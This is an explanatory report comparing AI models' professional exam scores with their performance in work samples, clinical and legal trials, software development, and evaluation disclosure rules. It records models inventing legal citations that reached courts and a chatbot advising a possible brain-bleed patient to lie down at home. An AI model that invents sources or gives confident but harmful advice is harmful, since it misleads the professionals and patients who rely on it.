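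The 65% may also understate AI's progress at Epoch. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. If researchers drop tasks from a test once AI can do them, the average score can stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

The group tested newer models a month later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general AI capability. Epoch's evidence is unusually close to a real decision about automation, but it covers only a few tasks at one organisation. The employer also set the standard, and its staff may easily spot faults in a machine's version of their own work.

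### Exam scores and work scores side by side

Few researchers test the same model on both a professional exam and a work sample, so every comparison below except the one in the first row combines separate studies. *OccuBench* (2026) tests agents on professional tasks in simulated environments across ten industries.

| Model | Exam score | Work-sample score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71%, US medical questions | 28%, matching patient cases (Alaa and colleagues) |
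| GPT-5.2 | 93.5%, bar multiple choice | 79.6%, tasks completed (*OccuBench*) |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8%, Spanish specialist exams in four health fields | 2.5%, freelance projects (Center for AI Safety) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0%, CFA Level III written answers | 1.3%, freelance projects (Center for AI Safety) |
| GPT-5.2 (exam), GPT-5.5 (work) | 93.5%, bar multiple choice | About 50–55% average mark, legal and business tasks (Sun and colleagues) |

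The newer models' exam scores are within three points of each other, while their work scores range from about 1% to 80%. Most of the pairs do not compare a profession's exam with work from the same profession. Gemini 3 Pro's 1.3% is evidence against the broad inference that a system able to pass professional exams can do any kind of professional work. It does not show that the model would be a bad financial analyst, because a CFA exam has little to do with animation.

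### Why the work scores differ so much

GPT-5.2 completed about 80% of the tasks in one test and 2.5% of those in the freelance index, so a difference in model age can't explain the gap. Much of it probably comes from the kind of output each test requires. The freelance index includes a lot of 3D design, video and audio, which a model has to produce in programs designed for people using a mouse and a screen.

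Models are getting better at using such programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Both models are newer than the top scorers on the freelance index and in the Berkeley study, so those results may already be out of date.

The software that connects a model to its tools can matter as much as the model. In the Berkeley study, GPT-5.4 passed 7.2% of tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding program, and 20.5% in another program, OpenClaw. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% in Codex and 21.1% in OpenClaw. Someone who saw only the Codex results would conclude that OpenAI had more than tripled its model's ability in one release, though the OpenClaw results barely changed. This is an extreme case, since Sun and colleagues estimate that among well-built programs of this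 kind, the choice of model makes about three times as much difference as the choice of program.

Results also vary widely with the marking method. On the easiest tier of the Berkeley tasks, GPT-5.5 earned 64.7% of the marks but passed 38.1% of the tasks. In Epoch's test, the work met 65% of the requirements, but none of it was acceptable. The Congressional Research Service used a similarly strict standard when it found that fewer than 3% of AI-written bill summaries were good enough. Which figure is more useful depends on how the work will be used. A draft that is two-thirds right can help a lawyer who plans to rewrite it, but a client who will file it unread needs it to be completely right.

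Simulated workplaces can also be tidier than real ones. *OccuBench* tested nine models for robustness to problems in the environment, and the share of tasks completed by one of them, Kimi K2.5, fell from 64.1% to 40.1% under the worst conditions. Real work often depends on context that nobody has written down, such as what a client rejected last time. At Epoch, even after receiving many examples of the house style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer produced a simple one.

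On the freelance index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. In coding, however, tasks that take people longer do tend to be harder for AI, according to the Center for AI Safety. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Judging AI by how long a task takes people is therefore risky in the same way as judging it by how hard people find an exam question.

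### Whether exam scores predicted later gains

Exam scores were a poor guide to when AI would take over professional work. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in March 2023, but when the freelance index appeared more than two years later, the best agent could replace a professional on only one project in forty.

In 2026, people could also make the opposite mistake of underestimating AI's progress. GPT-5.2 had already answered about 94% of questions correctly on the bar and Spanish exams, so its successors could improve by only about six points. On the freelance index, the top score rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. Anyone who tracked AI through exams would have seen progress level off just as freelance scores rose sharply. A reader who remembered only the 2.5% would also have missed the improvement.

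It is harder to say whether exam scores predict how models rank on professional work. Newer generations have generally done better on both, but so much improved between GPT-4 and Fable 5 that almost any test would have predicted better work from the newer models. A fairer comparison would use models of about the same age that score well below the maximum on an exam. Alaa and colleagues came close to this with seven models in medicine and found almost no relationship between exam scores and results on patient cases.

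*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about office tasks such as searching files and querying databases. Across 35 model configurations, rankings on standard AI tests were poor predictors of performance on these tasks, and newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones. But none of the tasks came from a licensed profession, and most of the models were open-weight. Roig's employer, Kamiwaza, also develops AI products for businesses.

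Models also rank differently from one work sample to another. GPT-5.5 passed slightly more of the Berkeley tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 succeeded on two and a half times as many freelance projects. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 in *OccuBench* by 79.6% to 71.5%, but trailed it on the freelance index by about four projects. Different tools and budgets may explain some of these reversals, but no exam could have correctly predicted both orders for either pair of models.

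General measures of capability have the same limitation among the leading models. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 ranked level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and below GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's capability index, according to Mantell and Stewart. But Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch's own work.

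## Trials and field records of people working with AI

Many patients and professionals use AI for advice but make the final decision themselves. To benefit, they have to describe the problem well enough, understand the answer and decide whether to trust it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a patient gives a chatbot enough information in 80% of cases, that the chatbot then answers correctly 95% of the time, and that the patient accepts 80% of its correct answers. If the patient is wrong in all other cases, they reach the right answer only about 61% of the time. But an expert can do better than the system alone by catching its mistakes.

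### The public and medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this on the public in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively, and a control group used any source they chose, such as a search engine. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly.

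| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | No worse than people using a model |

The control group's odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies the 47% in the table. People would therefore have done better at this task without the chatbots. The models' weakness in choosing an action also matters, because a patient can act sensibly without knowing the disease's name.

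Information was lost at several points in the conversations. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but only about a third of users named one in their answer. The models often suggested several conditions, and users had no reliable way to choose among them. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

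*Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, with the same main results. The researchers also found that two cheaper tests, medical exam questions and conversations with simulated patients, did not predict those results.

Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, the trial is strong evidence that access to these chatbots did not help with these scenarios. It is weaker evidence about people who are actually sick. They know their own symptoms and can answer follow-up questions, but they may be frightened or confused, which would make it harder to describe the problem.

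The three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with the leading models of late 2026. More medical knowledge could hardly change the result for identifying conditions, since the models already scored 95% alone, but better conversation might. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary AI assistant with one designed to ask for missing information. The ordinary assistant asked a clarifying question in 8.0% of its opening replies, compared with 87.7% for the other. People who tried both with their own health questions found the one designed to ask more helpful and better suited to their situation. Their ratings don't show whether its advice was more accurate, because users generally can't tell whether medical advice is right.

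In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how people decide what care they need. In interviews, users said they used the technology to gather and analyse information, but put it together and made the final decision themselves. In the accompanying randomised trial, a high-performing symptom-checking app raised the accuracy of people's decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%, while a language model left it at about 55%. The app may have helped more because symptom checkers usually lead users through a series of questions, or because it gave better advice.

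### Doctors working on written cases

Doctors know which symptoms to mention, so they should get more out of a chatbot than laypeople do. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal references and had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. The cases had never been public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave marks for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

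The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a moderate one. Doctors with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, a difference that could be due to chance.

GPT-4 alone scored 92%. That figure comes from only three attempts at the six cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined in advance, so it reflects their skill at prompting as well as the model's ability. By contrast, 14 of the 50 doctors had used the chatbot at most once before. The researchers suggested that doctors might have prompted it badly, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

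Other trials found clear benefits. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked on five cases about how to care for a patient, where several answers may be defensible. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also took around two minutes longer per case, so a clinic that measured only speed would have judged the chatbot a failure.

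The gain was much larger in Pakistan. According to LUMS, a university in Lahore, 58 doctors took part in a trial of GPT-4o as a diagnostic aid. Those who used it scored 71%, compared with 43% for those with only conventional online resources. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. The preprint *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that the researchers randomly assigned access to the model only after this training. The trial therefore measured the effect of access on trained doctors, and can't show how much of the gain depended on the training. The doctors without AI also scored far lower than their American counterparts, which left more room for improvement.

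### When doctors trust wrong answers

Average scores can hide new errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw the response of an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

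The doctors also judged whether CORA's sources supported its answers. Their judgment was useful when CORA was right, but dangerous when it was wrong:

| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

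In this study, a convincing citation made doctors much more likely to give up a correct answer, although regulators often treat citations as a safeguard because professionals can check them. The numbers in the second row are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

The published counts also imply that CORA alone answered about 87.5% of the questions correctly. The doctors would have done better on average by always copying it, but that would be a poor rule in practice because nobody would catch its mistakes. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. It also tested how doctors respond to advice on exam-style questions, which is limited evidence of how they treat patients.

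### Clinics with real patients

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during each visit. It runs on GPT-4o and shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians don't need to write a prompt or remember to ask for help, which removes one of the difficulties in the chatbot trials.

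*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians reviewed visit notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That is roughly one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

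A later trial in the same network measured patients' health more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the control group, but the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and only 90 AI patients. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, though the result was not statistically significant. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but a small one could still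 matter to a network with more than 1,000 visits a day.

The notes improved much more than the patients' outcomes. The odds that reviewers found an appropriate treatment plan in the notes were 71% higher in the AI group. Outcomes improved less partly because treatment rarely failed even without AI, which left few failures to prevent. The tool might also have improved clinicians' notes more than the care they gave.

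*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested that second possibility directly with community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each patient, a health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

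The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the written records rated the revised plans more highly, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The records leave out any symptom the health worker missed, so a plan can look sensible to someone reading them and still be wrong for the patient. The feedback also led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but to add unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia.

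This is a reason to be cautious about the fall in errors at Penda, which also came from reviews of written notes, but it doesn't refute that result because the tool, staff and clinics were different. The Nigerian study could not measure effects on health because the physicians treated every patient without using the model's advice.

AI can also save time without changing the doctor's decision. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a referral report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not. When patients had used the chatbot, specialists rated care coordination much more highly and patients found it easier to communicate. The chatbot asked the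 questions, so patients did not have to decide which details mattered.

### Law students with AI

Trials in law have found clearer gains in speed than in quality, at least with older models. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned law students to complete legal tasks with or without GPT-4, which had just outscored most human candidates on the bar exam. The model made the students much faster but improved the quality only slightly and inconsistently.

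Schwarcz and colleagues found larger improvements in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). Law students completed six tasks without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before answering. Both tools improved the quality of the work overall and raised productivity in most tasks. The significant productivity gains ranged from 34% to 140% with o1-preview and from 38% to 115% with Vincent.

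Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some invented material, while the work of those using Vincent contained about as little invented material as work done without AI. A law firm that looked only at productivity might choose o1-preview and notice the invented material only once a case was in court. These trials are good evidence of how the tools affect work on set tasks, but students have less experience than practising lawyers and no clients who would be harmed by their mistakes.

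### Invented citations in court

Court records show mistakes that reached a judge. In June 2023, three months after OpenAI announced GPT-4's bar exam score, a federal court in New York ruled on a lawyer's filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. The ruling is listed in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions that records the tool, the type of error and any penalty.

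Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 decisions in the database in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. According to Vaquill AI (2026), the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The total had therefore tripled in less than ten months.

Nobody knows how many court filings people have prepared with AI, so the count of 2,184 cases can't be converted into a rate. It would be about one in 460 if there had been a million such filings, and about one in 46,000 if there had been 100 million. The database also misses invented citations that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society warned that even the sample in its own analysis became outdated almost immediately.

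The increase is equally hard to interpret, because the count could rise even if the tools were becoming more accurate. More people may be using AI in court, judges may be checking more citations, or Charlotin may be hearing about more of the cases. The database includes people who represent themselves as well as lawyers, so the total doesn't measure professional misconduct.

The database does show that this kind of failure is common enough to burden courts. The bar exam is a poor test for it because candidates never have to find a case in a legal database and confirm that it exists. Tools built for legal research reduce the problem but do not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% for such tools. Those rates are shares of the questions the researchers asked, and they don't measure how often a lawyer would catch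 the error before filing.

### Programmers' output

Software development is a useful comparison because it leaves detailed records of each stage. Programmers save small changes as commits, propose larger sets of changes as pull requests for colleagues to review, and eventually publish a release for people to use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted into its codebase. By April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the share that the company later reverted had stayed flat.

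A public target can encourage people to split their work into smaller pieces, but He and colleagues found little sign of this. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The number of pull requests barely rose at the announcement but increased when each developer began to use AI, most of all among heavy users.

The company did not assign AI at random, so the doubling does not directly measure AI's effect. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a 46% increase, though some other methods gave smaller or statistically uncertain effects. The company placed no limit on AI spending, so its gains may be larger than most firms could expect.

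Much of the burden fell on reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated reviews became far more common. The rate of reversals stayed flat, which is some reassurance about quality, but with less careful review, people might also miss changes that need reversing.

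Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards the user. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The combined effect of three generations of AI tools shrank at each stage:

| Measure of work | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
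| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks in work that people still do, such as review. As a simplified example, if writing code takes 40% of the time needed for a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, matching the 180% increase in commits, each release takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 2.8, or 74%, of the original time. The same team can then publish about 35% more releases. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the team could publish only 67% more.

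In their statistical model, extra code can make up for only a little missing human work. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code could not replace any human work at the next stage.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four large software marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. They had no direct measure of quality, and their data leave out most software that companies build for themselves. But the results suggest that the doubling of pull requests at He and colleagues' company could correspond to a much smaller increase in finished products.

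Randomized experiments give a firmer answer about coding itself, though so far mostly for older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three company experiments covering 4,867 developers and found that an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Another study found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%. An accurate headline about either result could still mislead a manager whose staff, tools or projects differ from those studied.

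### Whether the model, the user or the setting causes the gap

In practice, someone has to collect the facts that an exam question would supply and then act on the answer, so work with an AI that scores well on exams can still fail in several ways.

Clinicians at Penda's clinics often did not fully follow AI Consult's advice, even when it was good. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had issued a red alert and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. A more knowledgeable model would do little for patients whose clinicians dismiss good advice.

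In Nigeria, the advice itself was less useful. The model made almost four recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move testing and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations but were barely better than chance at picking the helpful ones. Abaluck and colleagues then gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded. This improved its feedback, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Poor information therefore explains only some of the failure, and the rest comes from the model or from differences in clinical judgment that the notes don't capture.

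It would be unfair to blame users in the UK trial with the public for everything they left out. A person with a severe headache may not know that its sudden onset matters, and a doctor would ask about it. Whether the omission counts as the user's mistake or the model's depends on what the system is for. A chatbot offered directly to patients should ask for missing information, and licensing exams do not test whether it does.

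Programmers were limited mainly by their workplace, because AI produced code faster than colleagues could review it. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers concluded that gains depend on whether AI also eases the later stages of work. A company with this bottleneck may gain more from reorganising its reviews than from buying a model with a higher test score.

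## What developers must disclose, and do disclose, about evaluations

Readers can judge the trials involving doctors, law students and programmers fairly easily because the researchers published their samples, comparison groups and methods, but a company that announces its own model's exam score can choose how much of this information to disclose. The main laws and government programmes on advanced AI in the European Union and the United States deal mostly with severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons. None of those in force requires a developer to tell the public how it obtained an exam score.

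| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the public gets about evaluations | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | Summaries of severe-risk assessments for the most advanced models | Test results, methods and sample outputs |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Large developers' summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Summaries of risks from models that developers use internally |
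| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| US voluntary framework | Final since August 2026 but unpublished | Nothing required | Access to models before release |

### What Europe requires

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers must document how they tested such a model and what the results were, and show this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. The only document the article requires them to publish is a summary of the training content.

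This duty to keep records is not limited to severe risks, so it could cover an exam result. But *Annex XI*, which sets the records' minimum contents, lists evaluation methods and results only for models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks from the most advanced models that could seriously affect public health, security or society across the EU. For other models, the annex lists details such as architecture, licence and energy use, so it is unclear how much their developers must record about an exam score.

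Companies that build products on a model have stronger rights to information about it than its other users. The developer must tell them enough to understand what the model can and cannot do, subject to protection for trade secrets. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) normally requires the developer to answer their further questions within 14 days. A start-up building a contract-review tool could ask what a bar exam score involved, but a journalist or patient has no such right. The code only encourages developers to consider making the information public.

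Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A small open model that a hospital runs on its own computers could therefore legally come without evaluation results.

The code's safety and security chapter requires far more, though the European Commission describes it as relevant only to the small number of companies that make the most advanced models. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they put it on the market. The report must include every evaluation result relevant to systemic risk and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests and how the scores compare with human ones, where applicable. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of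 inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

Random samples prevent a developer from showing only its model's best answers, but five samples can miss less common faults. A fault that affected one output in five would appear in at least one sample about 67% of the time, while a fault that affected one in twenty would appear only 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

Developers have to publish a summary of the full report only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The summary needs only a "high-level" description of the results, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their security. A bar exam pass would probably not appear even in the full report, because the code's list of capabilities that could create systemic risk includes hacking, weapons, manipulation and evading human oversight, but not practising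 law or medicine.

The code's requirement that evaluations have "external validity" would suit exam claims well. It means that the results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use. For a bar exam score, that would mean acknowledging that clients, unlike exam questions, do not supply every relevant fact. But the requirement applies only to evaluations of systemic risk, and the evidence goes to the AI Office.

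Other parts of the AI Act come closer to professional work. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) point out that the Act requires developers to benchmark the accuracy of "high-risk" systems, a category based on what a system is for. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

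### What the United States requires

*California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, however well other models do on tests. It requires developers to publish basic facts about each covered model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

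A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A chatbot that gave thousands of patients bad advice, one at a time, would not qualify.

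The law also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or a company's own safety framework. If this rule had existed in 2023, OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on the bar exam would not have broken it. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to make risk assessments of internally used models confidential, exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

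New York's RAISE Act will do little to help people interpret exam scores. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the final version, signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. The Act bans any developer of a covered model from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but has no provision for enforcing that ban.

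The federal government has concentrated on hacking. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models, with protections against disclosure. The order does not require developers to publish results, and it rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

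Even the framework's terms are not public. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit, Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Secrecy is harder to defend for the terms on which companies take part than for test results that reveal how to break into computer systems.

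Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none is law yet. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act, all of which would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. For now, inflated claims about a model's professional abilities fall mainly under general rules against misleading advertising, such as those the FTC used against DoNotPay.

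### What the voluntary standards ask for

Many developers publish test results in a model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, performance and limitations. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Some companies publish longer versions called system cards, and California accepts either document as a way to comply with its law. The format leaves developers a lot of discretion, so several groups have produced more specific guidance.

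The US standards institute, NIST, drafted voluntary guidance on automated tests of language models and took public comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Medical researchers can use TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist published in 2025 for studies of language models. It covers details such as the model's version, prompts and temperature.

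*EvalCards* (2025) offers a standard template for reporting evaluations, based on a literature review of common reporting problems and how they affect people who rely on the results. The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (2026) brings together public results and documentation and measures how complete they are. It depends partly on a community repository, so it misses results that nobody has added.

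Seven items come up repeatedly in guidance of this kind. The table shows what each involves and how the safety chapter of the EU code deals with it. The chapter requires some of them in the report to the AI Office and gives others only as examples of how a developer can show that an evaluation was rigorous.

| Item | What to report | Treatment in the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model and the date of the test | Required: comparison of scores across versions |
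| Prompts | Instructions and any worked examples | Required: how the developer got the best performance from the model |
| Tools | Search, calculators or other software | Required: an updated report if new tools materially change what the model can do |
| Number of runs | How many attempts, and how they produced the final score | Example of rigour: repeated runs under different conditions |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error | Example of rigour: tests of statistical significance |
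| Human baseline | Who the people were and how they took the test | Required where a comparison applies |
| Contamination check | The method and what it found | Example of rigour: keeping test data out of training |

The number of runs and the margin of error are easy to confuse. Suppose a model scores 90% on 200 exam questions. Its score on another 200 questions of the same kind could easily be about four percentage points higher or lower, because some questions happen to suit the model. Running the original 200 questions fifty times would average out the model's inconsistency from run to run but would not remove this uncertainty. In a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate each question's difficulty.

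These standards do much less to prevent people from misinterpreting a score. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published a best-practice document in July that leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. A developer could follow such guidance closely and still compare its model with the wrong group of people. NIST has shown some interest in people who read evaluations. In August, NIST (2026) invited users of evaluation reports, including business decision-makers and procurement specialists, to comment on another draft.

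*Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof that an evaluation is good, although the score measures only how well they documented it. The project team hopes to link its records to a preregistration system, in which evaluators publish their plan before they run a test. This would make it harder for a developer to try several methods and report only the most flattering result.

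### How often researchers follow good practice

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 AI tests. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 conference papers down to 522, and experts then excluded another 77. Of the remaining 445 papers, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 35.2% compared the new test with other tests of similar abilities. About half as many reported uncertainty.

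Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their tests were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. One researcher testing "legal reasoning", for example, may mean applying a stated rule, while another may mean noticing which rule is relevant.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers separately assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some omissions may also be harmless, since not every test needs a human baseline. The review recorded only whether a paper made a comparison with people, so a percentile based on a poorly chosen reference group would count the same as one based on a good group.

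Bean and colleagues studied papers that introduced new tests, not the reports in which companies announce new models. Companies have a stronger commercial interest in high scores, and their announcements usually appear without peer review, so their reporting could be worse, though they also have more money for repeated runs and human comparisons. In SB 53, California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting on their safety practices consistently and sufficiently, but it gave no compliance rate.

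Branford and Kraft describe two cases in which companies left out information that readers needed. In one, OpenAI advertised its o3 model's performance on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI, at the end of 2024. OpenAI had paid for the test's creation, and the two organisations had agreed not to disclose this until OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI had also promised not to train the model on the problems, but only verbally.

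Branford and Kraft conclude that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy evaluation. The deal does not show that o3's score was wrong, and a company may have good reasons to fund a test that nobody else will pay for. But readers who did not know about the funding had no reason to ask who could see the problems. Disclosing all seven items in the table would not have revealed the funding, which is a good argument for adding its source to the list.

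The other case is Meta's Llama 4 models, released in 2025. Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. Even if each score was accurate, the scores together could mislead readers, because no single model had achieved all of them. Stating the exact version beside every score would have made this obvious.

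### What closer scrutiny found

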